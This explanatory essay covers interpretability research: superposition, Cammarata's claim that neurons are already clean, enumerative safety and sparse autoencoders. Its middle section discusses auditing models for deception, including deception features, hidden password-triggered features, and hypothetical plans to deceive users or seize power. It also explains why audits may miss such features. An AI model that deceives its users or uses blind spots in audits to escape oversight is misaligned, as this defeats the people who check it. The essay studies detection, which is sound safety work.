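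Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones. If so, a readable circuit would connect the larger network's neurons, which correspond to directions in the real network. Tracing individual neurons would still work where a neuron represents only one feature, as the curve detectors seem to.

### What the toy results can support

"Toy Models of Superposition" says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The researchers expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over. They were much less sure about the geometry and the sudden jumps they saw during training. Some of the shapes seemed too elegant to be true, and the researchers thought there was a good chance that these were at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

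Superposition may also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause large errors. Because of interference, an attacker can make slight changes to many unrelated features that add up to a false signal on an important one. In the toy networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. But there are other good explanations for adversarial examples, and the team was hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to them in practice.

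The experiments show that training produces superposition when features are numerous and sparse and ignoring them raises the training loss. They can't show that a language model's features meet those conditions, because the researchers supplied the features. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), a follow-up by Henighan, Carter and colleagues, acknowledges that the 2022 work covered only networks with unlimited data, which have no chance to memorise a fixed set of examples.

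Evidence on computation in superposition has also been slow to arrive. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, a later post, still describes concrete examples as few. It presents a handmade solution for a network that must recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames, a task related to the Michael Jordan problem. A network then trained on the same task learned to use the handmade mechanism only in part.

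Even so, the toy model gave a specific mechanism for something researchers kept seeing, and Anthropic planned its next several years of interpretability research around it. The team hoped that listing every feature in a model would support claims about safety, but superposition made this difficult. Dictionary learning looked like a way to undo superposition after training.

### Cammarata's challenge

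On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that rejects much of this reasoning. He had helped create the view he now disputes as a co-author of *Zoom In*, which introduced the neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. He later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. Cammarata argues that he and others misread the classic evidence, and that researchers can study most neurons directly without first training a second network to untangle them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

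Part of Cammarata's method is to look again at a neuron and describe it without listing nouns. He returned to the pictures that activated the cat and car neuron, looked for something they might have in common, and settled on a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes lower its output, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata says InceptionV1 contains more than a hundred neurons of this type, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. That would also explain why a car feature seemed to spread across neurons for dogs, which *Zoom In* had taken as a sign of superposition.

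This is plausible but not yet as convincing as the case for curve detectors. The equivalent of the test with artificial curves would be to draw plain V shapes and see whether they activate the neuron about as strongly as cats and cars do. Cat legs also need an explanation. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

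Cammarata's experiment on the last layer of InceptionV1 is stronger evidence, because it changes the network. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer. He blames architectural faults that overloaded the later layers, and says weak tools for viewing them made the problem worse. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated features together, the mixing should have remained, since the number of features to learn had not changed. But the SoLU experience is a reason for some caution, since a new architecture can make more neurons readable while hiding other features.

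Cammarata proposes an alternative explanation he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one thing, then related things, each of which can lead to more. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron, in a frontier language model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found "pr" words.

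Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, so the grouping reveals little about what the network has learned. The grouping is more informative under recursive generalization, where features share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. Cats and cars are a poor test because both theories could explain why they share a neuron. They seldom dominate the same photograph, so the toy model would predict that they might share one, and Cammarata's account predicts the same if they have a similar shape. A better test would use things that resemble each other and often appear together, since the toy networks gave features that often appear together separate directions when there was room.

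### What the 90% figure counts

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Around 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

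A pole is one sign of a neuron's output. Many current language models use neurons that compute two numbers from the input, pass one through a nonlinear function, and multiply the two. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can either add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Counting the two signs separately is sensible if the network uses them separately, but it also makes the result easier to reconcile with superposition than the essay's title suggests. In the two-feature example, W = [1, −1] stores two unrelated features in a single dimension, one on the positive side and one on the negative. This is the simplest case of superposition, and a count of poles would score it as perfectly clean.

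IBTimes UK compared the 90% estimate with a figure of about 2% from Cammarata's 2023 work at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. The difference between the two figures is not good evidence of progress in understanding neurons, because the new estimate comes from a different model, counts poles rather than neurons, and depends on whether a pole seems to have one main function.

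Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This is a fairer comparison with the 1.7%, and with 500 neurons the sampling error is only about four points either way. The two figures still use different standards, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if a short description of it predicts less than half of its activity, especially if the description leaves out the offshoots and the weak activations. In the SoLU tests, a year before the 1.7% result, people quickly found a clear hypothesis for 35% of neurons in ordinary transformers. Most of the gap between 1.7% and 70% may therefore come from what counts as success, so I would not read any of these percentages as a property of the networks alone.

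Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a related complaint. He found the work interesting but called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His worry is reasonable, because a sufficiently imaginative person or language model can find something in common between almost any two things. To guard against this, a good description should let somebody else predict which new inputs will activate the neuron.

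### The first follow-up tests

Goodfire published its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue that neurons are sparse and predictable, and that they can be described concisely. They group the circuits around each neuron into modes to see whether it has one use or several. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for "tornado". They also test written descriptions of neurons in several ways, including using them to simulate how a neuron will fire. These tests are closer to what Nanda's objection requires than a judgement that the neuron has one main job.

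Their sparsity test addresses the concern about weak activations raised by the toy model. For each token, the team kept only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and set the rest to zero. This model sends each token through only some blocks of neurons, called experts. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, while leaving one always-active expert untouched, raised the loss by just 2.9%. The weaker activations, where unrelated meanings are most likely to mix, therefore contribute little to the model's average performance. They could still matter in rare cases, which would barely affect the average.

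These figures come from one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary, single-block models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons still rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Explaining a single prediction therefore takes more work as models grow, even if every neuron has a good label. This doesn't show that the neurons are unclean, since a model could use many neurons that each have a clear meaning.

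The third test came from Anthropic's fellowship program. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks like a mixture of scripture and hacking when judged by its inputs, but it has a single effect on the output. It promotes the word "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention John.

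Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is fairly direct evidence against the kind of sharing in the absolute-value network, where a shared neuron writes to two unrelated outputs every time it fires. It is less informative about neurons that use their positive and negative signs for different things. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

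Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition would be hard to avoid elsewhere in the network. Each layer of GPT-3 has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If most of those neurons stand for different things, a single layer writes more features to the stream than can all be perpendicular. Clean neurons would still give researchers a much better place to interpret the model than the residual stream.

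Completeness is the harder problem for an audit. Nanda worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and labeling both neurons correctly would not reveal the plan. An unexplained 2% of the neurons in a model the size of GPT-3 would be more than 90,000 neurons.

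## The aim of listing every feature

Anthropic hoped that a list of all of a model's features would make it more confident that the model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. In the strategic section of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues write that much of their interest in superposition is practical, and that such a list was the most promising tool they could see for this purpose. Olah described the same hope in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal note about the team's long-term goals. He called it a "north star" for the research and said it had "a significant chance of not working".

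### From inputs to features

"The model never lies" is a claim about every possible input, whereas machine learning tests normally measure averages. If testers draw a million prompts at random from ordinary use and the model lies on none of them, they can say with 95% confidence that it lies on fewer than about three in a million prompts of that kind. They have learned almost nothing about other kinds of prompts, and they can't try every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens.

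A list of features would be long, but researchers could in principle get to the end of it. The argument then goes like this:

1. Whatever the input, the model computes its output from features and the weights that connect them.
2. A given kind of behaviour, such as deliberate lying, requires a certain kind of circuit among those features.
3. Researchers go through all the features and find no such circuit.
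4. The model therefore can't behave that way on any input, including inputs that nobody tried.

Elhage and colleagues also hoped that a list of every feature would help with "unknown unknowns", problems nobody thinks to test for, such as the hidden rifle rule in Olah's auditing game.

If every feature had its own neuron, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. Superposition prevents this, and it also prevents them from finding features one at a time by subtracting each direction they identify and searching what is left. For example, the triangle from the toy networks has three features in two dimensions. Removing the first feature's direction leaves one dimension, with the other two features at opposite ends of it, so the search finds only one direction for both.

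Conversely, anyone who knew all the directions could use compressed sensing, a family of methods for recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, to work out which features are active. Elhage and colleagues therefore call any method that can list all the features a "solution to superposition". One option was to train models without superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on hidden activity achieved this but raised the loss, and the team expected a large drop in performance in real language models. The other main option was to find the directions after training, which became Anthropic's dictionary learning program.

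The idea is now known as enumerative safety, though the strategic discussion in the toy-models paper doesn't use that name. Nanda gave an early written definition in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (December 2022), and *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critical essay from 2023, attributes the wording to him. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls enumerative safety an "ambitious dream" and credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues. So the idea seems to be Anthropic's, but it is less clear who coined the name. Nanda may have coined it or written down a phrase his colleagues already used.

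### Deception features in an honest model

Elhage and colleagues note in a footnote that a model that needs to represent the world will also represent bad behaviour, so they reject the idea of using the list to check that a model has no deception feature. To summarise *Othello*, for example, a model needs some way to represent that Iago is lying. If a search found no deception feature in a capable model, the most likely explanation would be that the search had missed it.

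They therefore change the claim. Instead of

there is no feature that represents deception

they suggest something like

no feature that represents deception takes part in circuits X, Y or Z

where X might be the circuit that chooses what an assistant tells its user.

A list of features can't establish this second claim. An honest model and a dishonest one could have exactly the same features, including one for deception that becomes active when they read Iago's lines. The feature would help both models predict how Othello reacts, but different connections would let it also influence what the dishonest model tells its own users. Anthropic later took the same position on the deception and power-seeking features it found in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) argues that their mere existence shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a truly satisfactory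 analysis would probably require understanding the circuits those features are part of.

Listing circuits as well as features is a much bigger task. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, not counting paths through a third feature. Most of those connections are presumably negligible, but someone would have to check them before making a claim about all of them.

The new claim also lacks part of the list's appeal, because researchers can't specify X, Y and Z without knowing in advance which kinds of circuit would be dangerous. A full list might still reveal a strange feature that nobody expected, but researchers could miss a dangerous arrangement of ordinary features.

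*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* uses a similar point to argue that the whole strategy is doomed. It claims that no feature is good or bad in itself, and that a feature resembling a gun might only mean that the model can recognise guns. It dismisses Olah's version as the same plan with circuits in place of features. That dismissal seems too quick, because a circuit could show whether the gun feature leads to a warning or to something worse. The essay's example of situational awareness is harder to answer. A model's awareness of its own situation might consist of features for the date, its location and what its users need. Removing them would make the model less useful, and a circuit that combined them might look like ordinary competence.

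### What the argument needs

Even with circuits added, the list has to be complete, and nobody knows how long a complete list would be. Elhage and colleagues borrow a rough limit from compressed sensing. For a network with *m* dimensions to store *n* features in recoverable form, each active with probability *p*, *m* must be at least of the order of

n · p · log(1/p)

Ignoring an unknown constant factor, this allows about 1.8 million features in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions if each is active on one token in a thousand, and nearly 900 million if each is active on one token in a million. The length of the list therefore depends heavily on how rarely each feature is active.

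Researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture ran into this problem in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active features. The autoencoder recovered almost all the true features when its dictionary had one to eight times as many entries as there were features. They didn't know the true number of features in a real language model, so they looked for indirect signs that a dictionary was large enough. One sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since two wrong dictionaries would probably be wrong in different ways. The results from a small six-layer model looked so different from those on artificial data that the team needed more experiments to interpret them.

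Researchers also can't tell whether a dictionary is complete by checking how well the model performs with it in place. Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature that is active on one token in a million, and the loss on that token rises by one nat as a result. The average loss then rises by a millionth of a nat, which is too little to notice. Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might change its outputs fairly little, because the remaining 5% might handle many of the most common predictions. The average loss would therefore barely change even if the dictionary lacked a feature that causes a rare and dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet turned out to be far from complete.

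The list must also use the right units. Imagine a model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine entries, such as "red circle" and "blue square", and still rebuild every activation. Anyone who traced circuits through those entries would miss that the model handles colour and shape separately. A bigger dictionary makes this mistake easier, so researchers can't simply keep adding entries until the list is complete. Bushnaq goes further and says that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations at all. Elhage and colleagues were unsure what should count as a feature. Their paper's working definition was roughly a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron, but they said they weren't overly attached to it.

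Even a complete list in the right units would be hard to label and check. At ten minutes per feature, one person would need more than 800 working years to get through ten million features. If 99.9% of the labels were correct, 10,000 would still be wrong. A check limited to features labelled as deceptive would miss a deception feature with a harmless label.

Finally, safety claims must hold on all inputs, including ones unlike any that researchers have seen. Elhage and colleagues concluded that studying a model one topic at a time was unlikely to support such claims. They had considered this approach because they found that features which occur together tend to have perpendicular directions, so a model might appear to have no superposition on a narrow enough topic.

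Dictionary learning has a similar weakness, because it learns features from a sample of activations. If a feature responds only to a secret password, and the password never appears in the sample, there is no data from which to learn that feature. The list therefore still depends on inputs, although it was meant to free researchers from relying on the ones they tried. It depends on them less than ordinary testing does. A deception feature only has to be active somewhere in the sample, perhaps while the model processes a novel. Researchers can then use the weights to look for dangerous connections without finding a prompt that makes the model lie.

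Listing every feature only helps if the relevant features exist before the dangerous situation arises. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes Hubinger's comparison with a factory robot that has no plan for being in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power might have no plan to do so, yet still make one when the chance comes. Researchers would have to recognise the danger from its general ability to plan and its goals.

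### Olah's answer to the problem of scale

Olah knew that millions of features were too many for people to study one by one. He mainly hoped that features form families. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 differ mostly in orientation, and the connections between them follow the same pattern. In the SoLU models, the team had seen neurons that seemed to stand for "token X in language Y". If a model had such features for 10,000 words in 20 languages, a person could understand 200,000 features by learning one rule with two variables.

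The weights might help researchers find these families. When a vision network has separate branches, similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch, though this pattern did not hold in later layers, probably because of superposition. A small experiment in the Circuits thread found signs of the same organization in a network without branches. Olah expected related features to be more strongly connected to each other, which would let researchers draw a map of the model from its weights. If features are universal, much of that map would also apply to the next model.

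This would make a large model far easier to understand, but it would help less with supporting a claim about every feature. A hidden rule like the one about dogs, cats and rifles is an exception to the patterns around it, so someone who assumed that every feature in a family followed the same general rule would miss it. A computer could check each feature against its family's general rule, which should be easier than interpreting 200,000 features from scratch.

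Olah was less enthusiastic about having AI systems do the analysis, though he thought there was a significant chance it would turn out to be very important. He compared it with the four-colour theorem, which computers have proved but no human can follow, and admitted that part of his objection was aesthetic. His more serious worry was that researchers would need a reason to trust a model that audits another, and many ways of establishing that trust would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods. He wanted people to be able to do interpretability entirely by themselves, if possible. Otherwise, he saw a possible middle ground in which AI speeds up the research and people still verify the important parts.

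### The strong feature hypothesis

The enumeration argument also depends on a much stronger assumption than the experiments on superposition support. There is good evidence that models represent many things as directions. Under the strong feature hypothesis, they represent everything this way, and each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. A catalogue of features would fully describe the model only if this stronger hypothesis were true.

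Some interpretability researchers question the aim of listing every feature. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at which inputs made the counter active would struggle to explain it. A language model could contain similar internal variables, and their meaning would depend on the circuits that use them.

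The philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations raises a deeper problem. A system can follow a rule without storing it anywhere. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, might choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The program records its choice, but its reasons may not be stored in any single place. Bacteria behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce, though presumably no part of a bacterium represents that goal. A model could likewise pursue a goal through many small habits without having a feature that represents that goal.

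This is a strong objection to concluding that a model lacks a goal because it has no feature for that goal, but a weaker one to interpretability in general. A language model probably doesn't contain a search like AlphaZero's, and the habits that make up a tacit goal must still be somewhere in its weights. A complete account of the circuits would include them. But researchers would have to recognise which goal the habits make up, and they couldn't learn that from a list of labelled features.

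Researchers can still use features to find examples of bad behaviour despite these problems. An incomplete dictionary can contain a feature that helps a model lie to its users, and tracing that one circuit would provide important evidence. Anthropic gave a similar purpose for the work in a strategy statement that Olah posted on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research. It called interpretability a "high-risk, high-reward bet" and said the work could show whether AI safety is much harder than people hope, and provide evidence that would persuade the world. Nanda, who had defined enumerative safety in his glossary, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the field needs a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

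## Sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: training models that don't have it, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combining the two.

Training a model without superposition seemed likely to hurt its performance, but Elhage and colleagues saw a possible way to avoid this. The main limit on a model is computation, and a mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its neurons on each token. It can therefore have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so its features have less need to share them. The combined approach was to reduce superposition slightly and then decode the simpler model that resulted. Training should settle at a level of superposition where a slight change barely affects the loss, so researchers could remove a little without making the model much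 worse.

The team tried the first approach, training models without superposition, but abandoned it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team even trained models in which only one neuron fires at a time. This eliminates superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

A model with a single neuron can reach a lower loss when that neuron represents two features instead of one. Suppose the input always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by its own token. The neuron either fires or doesn't. If it fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Language models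 train on this type of loss, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not give every neuron a single meaning.

The remaining approach was decoding after training, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* announced that the team was now concentrating on it. The team hoped either to find superposition in real models or to get good evidence against the approach. Some early decompositions had suggested simple hypotheses, but the team was not yet persuaded that they were more than a convenient way of looking at the model.

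Anthropic settled on the sparse autoencoder, a tool that owed much to other groups. Bricken and colleagues credit the Conjecture researchers with focusing on it while Anthropic still considered it one option among several. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working in parallel, built on Conjecture's report and published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, the month before Anthropic's paper. They worked mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, and training an autoencoder took less than an hour on one GPU.

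### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one wide hidden layer. It learns to encode an activation vector x from the language model as a code in which most entries are zero, and to reconstruct x from that code.

The encoder computes the code:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

x̂ = b_d + W_d f = b_d + Σ_i f_i d_i

Each column d_i of W_d is one direction in the dictionary, and f_i measures how active that learned feature is. The vectors b_d and b_e are biases. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

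‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

over a large sample of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the feature activations and so pushes most of them to zero. The weight λ sets how strongly it does so. Every d_i must have length one, because otherwise the network could double all the directions, halve all the activations and get the same reconstruction for half the penalty.

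This loss does not reward features for being understandable to people. It also does not depend on what the language model does with the activation afterwards, so Bricken and colleagues could later use that as an independent check on their features.

Choosing λ is difficult without known features to compare against. On Conjecture's artificial data, the autoencoder recovered the true features over nearly a tenfold range of λ, and larger dictionaries needed larger values of λ.

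Standard dictionary learning methods instead search for the best code for each activation in many steps. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods but chose an autoencoder for two reasons. It scales to billions of examples, and the older methods might find features that the model can't use. A neuron in an MLP layer applies only one weighted sum and one nonlinear function to its input, so a more powerful search could find features that are out of the model's reach. The autoencoder's encoder has about the same limits as the model. In May, though, Anthropic had found sparse autoencoders more fragile and more sensitive to their settings than the older methods.

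### Three features in two dimensions

The triangle from the toy networks is a simple example of what this encoder can miss. Three unit vectors, d₁, d₂ and d₃, lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others. Suppose the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and has no biases, so that f_i = ReLU(d_i · x).

If the activation is 2d₁, the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0), which is exactly right.

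Now let the second feature be active too, with x = 2d₁ + d₂. The dot products are

- d₁ · x = 2 − ½ = 1.5
- d₂ · x = −1 + 1 = 0
- d₃ · x = −1 − ½ = −1.5

and the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The interference from d₁ exactly cancels the second feature, which disappears, and the first feature comes out too small. The decoder returns 1.5d₁. The missing part is ½d₁ + d₂, whose squared length is ¼ + 1 − ½ = 0.75.

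Training may not correct this, because the true code (2, 1, 0) has a larger L1 penalty, even though it has no reconstruction error.

| Code | Squared error | Sum of activations | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True code (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3λ |
| Miss (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 + 1.5λ |
| Shrunken code (2 − λ, 1 − λ, 0) | λ² | 3 − 2λ | 3λ − λ² |

The miss has a lower loss than the true code when 0.75 + 1.5λ is less than 3λ, which happens for any λ above 0.5. At λ = 0.6, the loss is 1.65 for the miss and 1.8 for the true code.

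The last row is the best code for this input when λ is below 1. It keeps both features but understates each by λ, and its total loss at λ = 0.6 is 1.44. At λ = 1, the best code also drops the second feature. So a moderate penalty makes features appear weaker than they are, and a strong one removes the weaker features entirely.

Bricken and colleagues let the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's. In their trained autoencoders, the encoder vectors of similar features tilted away from each other, which reduced confusion between them. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for both without losing performance on the residual stream. In the triangle, separate weights only partly help the encoder find the shrunken code, because no single weighted sum followed by a ReLU gives the right value for every pair of directions. For example, an encoder vector that gives 1 for d₁ and 0 for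 d₂ must give −1 for d₃, since the three directions add up to zero. It correctly gives 2 for 2d₁ + d₂, but it gives 1 for 2d₁ + d₃.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists later designs that try to avoid the shrinkage. Gated autoencoders calculate separately whether a feature is active and how active it is. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each activation, and TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep a fixed number K of features per input. Researchers still have to choose K. In one test on artificial data with 128 known features, TopK recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 and 23.4% at K = 50.

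### Reviving dead features

Some learned features stop firing during training, and these dead features waste places in the dictionary. Once a feature's ReLU outputs zero on every input, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so training has no signal to revive it.

Bricken and colleagues revived them by resampling, four times in the first 100,000 of a million training steps:

1. They listed every feature that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
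2. They computed the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random activations.
3. For each dead feature they drew one of these activations at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that badly reconstructed activations were the most likely picks.
4. They rescaled that activation to length one and made it the feature's new dictionary direction.
5. They pointed the encoder vector the same way, at a fifth of the average length for live features, and set its bias to zero.

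The feature then restarts from an input that the rest of the dictionary reconstructs poorly. Its short encoder vector keeps its activations small at first, so that it doesn't interfere with the features that already work.

Cunningham and colleagues had much more trouble with dead features on MLP layers than on the residual stream. The purpose was to find more features than there were neurons, but in one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to interpret, which left fewer usable features than neurons.

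### Inside a layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. Elhage and colleagues had interpreted a one-layer model without MLPs by multiplying out its matrices. Bricken and colleagues called the version with an MLP layer "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". A small model probably has fewer features to find. Because no layers follow the MLP, each feature has an almost linear effect on the output scores, so that effect is easy to calculate.

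The team trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset. It then recorded MLP activations for 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and trained autoencoders on about 8 billion of the resulting vectors. More data made the features look sharper. Dictionary sizes ranged from 512 to 131,072, and the paper focuses on one with 4,096 features, eight for each neuron.

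Anthropic announced "more than 4000 features", counting the whole dictionary of 4,096. Of these, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. The team excluded both groups, so its analysis covers 3,636 features, about seven per neuron.

The most thorough case study concerns a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% at high activations. The feature does not fire on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead.

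The team then tested whether the model uses the feature. The feature mostly raises the scores of tokens that make up Arabic characters. When the researchers subtracted its contribution from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced text consistent with their interpretation.

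A search through individual neurons would have missed the Arabic feature. The neuron whose activity best matches it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small fraction of that mixture. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

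The researchers did similar studies of features for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64. For DNA, they compared the feature with a simple program that recognises strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the disagreements they examined, the feature was right and the program was too strict, for instance because it missed a sequence divided by a space. The researchers acknowledge that they chose these features because they were easy to check. It would be harder to write a program that recognises text about fantasy games.

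Nanda, in a comment published with the paper, reported that the main results held up on another one-layer model. He found that 92% of his features were spread over more than ten neurons, and only 4% matched a single neuron. This is some evidence against Cammarata's view that single neurons already represent single features, though features should need to share neurons far more in a layer of 512 than in the large models Cammarata studied. More than half of Nanda's features activated rarely, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

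### Comparing features with neurons

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored a random sample of features and neurons, without knowing which were which, to see whether typical features were as clear as the hand-picked ones. Each could score up to 14 points, based on how confident he was in his interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fit both the inputs and the effects on the output. The examples covered the full range of activation strengths, whereas the team's earlier tests had relied mostly on the strongest activations.

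The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it comes from one rater, who scored 412 activation ranges across 162 features and neurons. Blinding may also have been imperfect, since someone who works with both every day might recognise a neuron from its messy examples.

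The team also used Claude to evaluate features on a larger scale. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used the explanation to predict how strongly the feature would fire on new text. Its predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons. In a second test, Claude judged which tokens a feature or neuron should make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

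One control casts doubt on the first of these tests. The team shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The features from this scrambled model had a higher median score on predicting activations than those from the trained model. Many of them fired on one particular token, such as "span", which made them trivial to explain. The others were about as hard to explain as neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers across several model sizes and layers.

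A good explanation of when a feature fires can therefore describe the text without revealing much about the model. The test on output tokens is more convincing because scores for the scrambled model fell to chance. The evidence from removing features or fixing them at a high value is also more convincing. The autoencoder never received information about the model's outputs, so it could not fit its features to them.

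Cunningham and colleagues used a similar automated test on a six-layer Pythia model. Their features scored well above single coordinates of the residual stream and above directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last. They suggest that features in later layers may be better explained by their effects, which the test did not measure.

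### How much of the layer the features explain

A dictionary of clear features could still leave out most of what the layer does. To measure how much the autoencoder captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activations with its reconstruction and had the model predict text. The loss rose by 21% as much as it did when they set all the activations to zero, so by this measure the 4,096 features recovered 79% of what the MLP layer contributes. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

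These figures are less impressive than they sound. The team expects a long tail of rare features, each reducing the loss very little, so the last few per cent could depend on more features than all the rest. Deleting the whole layer is also a generous baseline. In informal tests, the team got similarly high percentages from a new transformer with a much smaller MLP layer, even though the smaller layer would not count as an explanation of the larger one.

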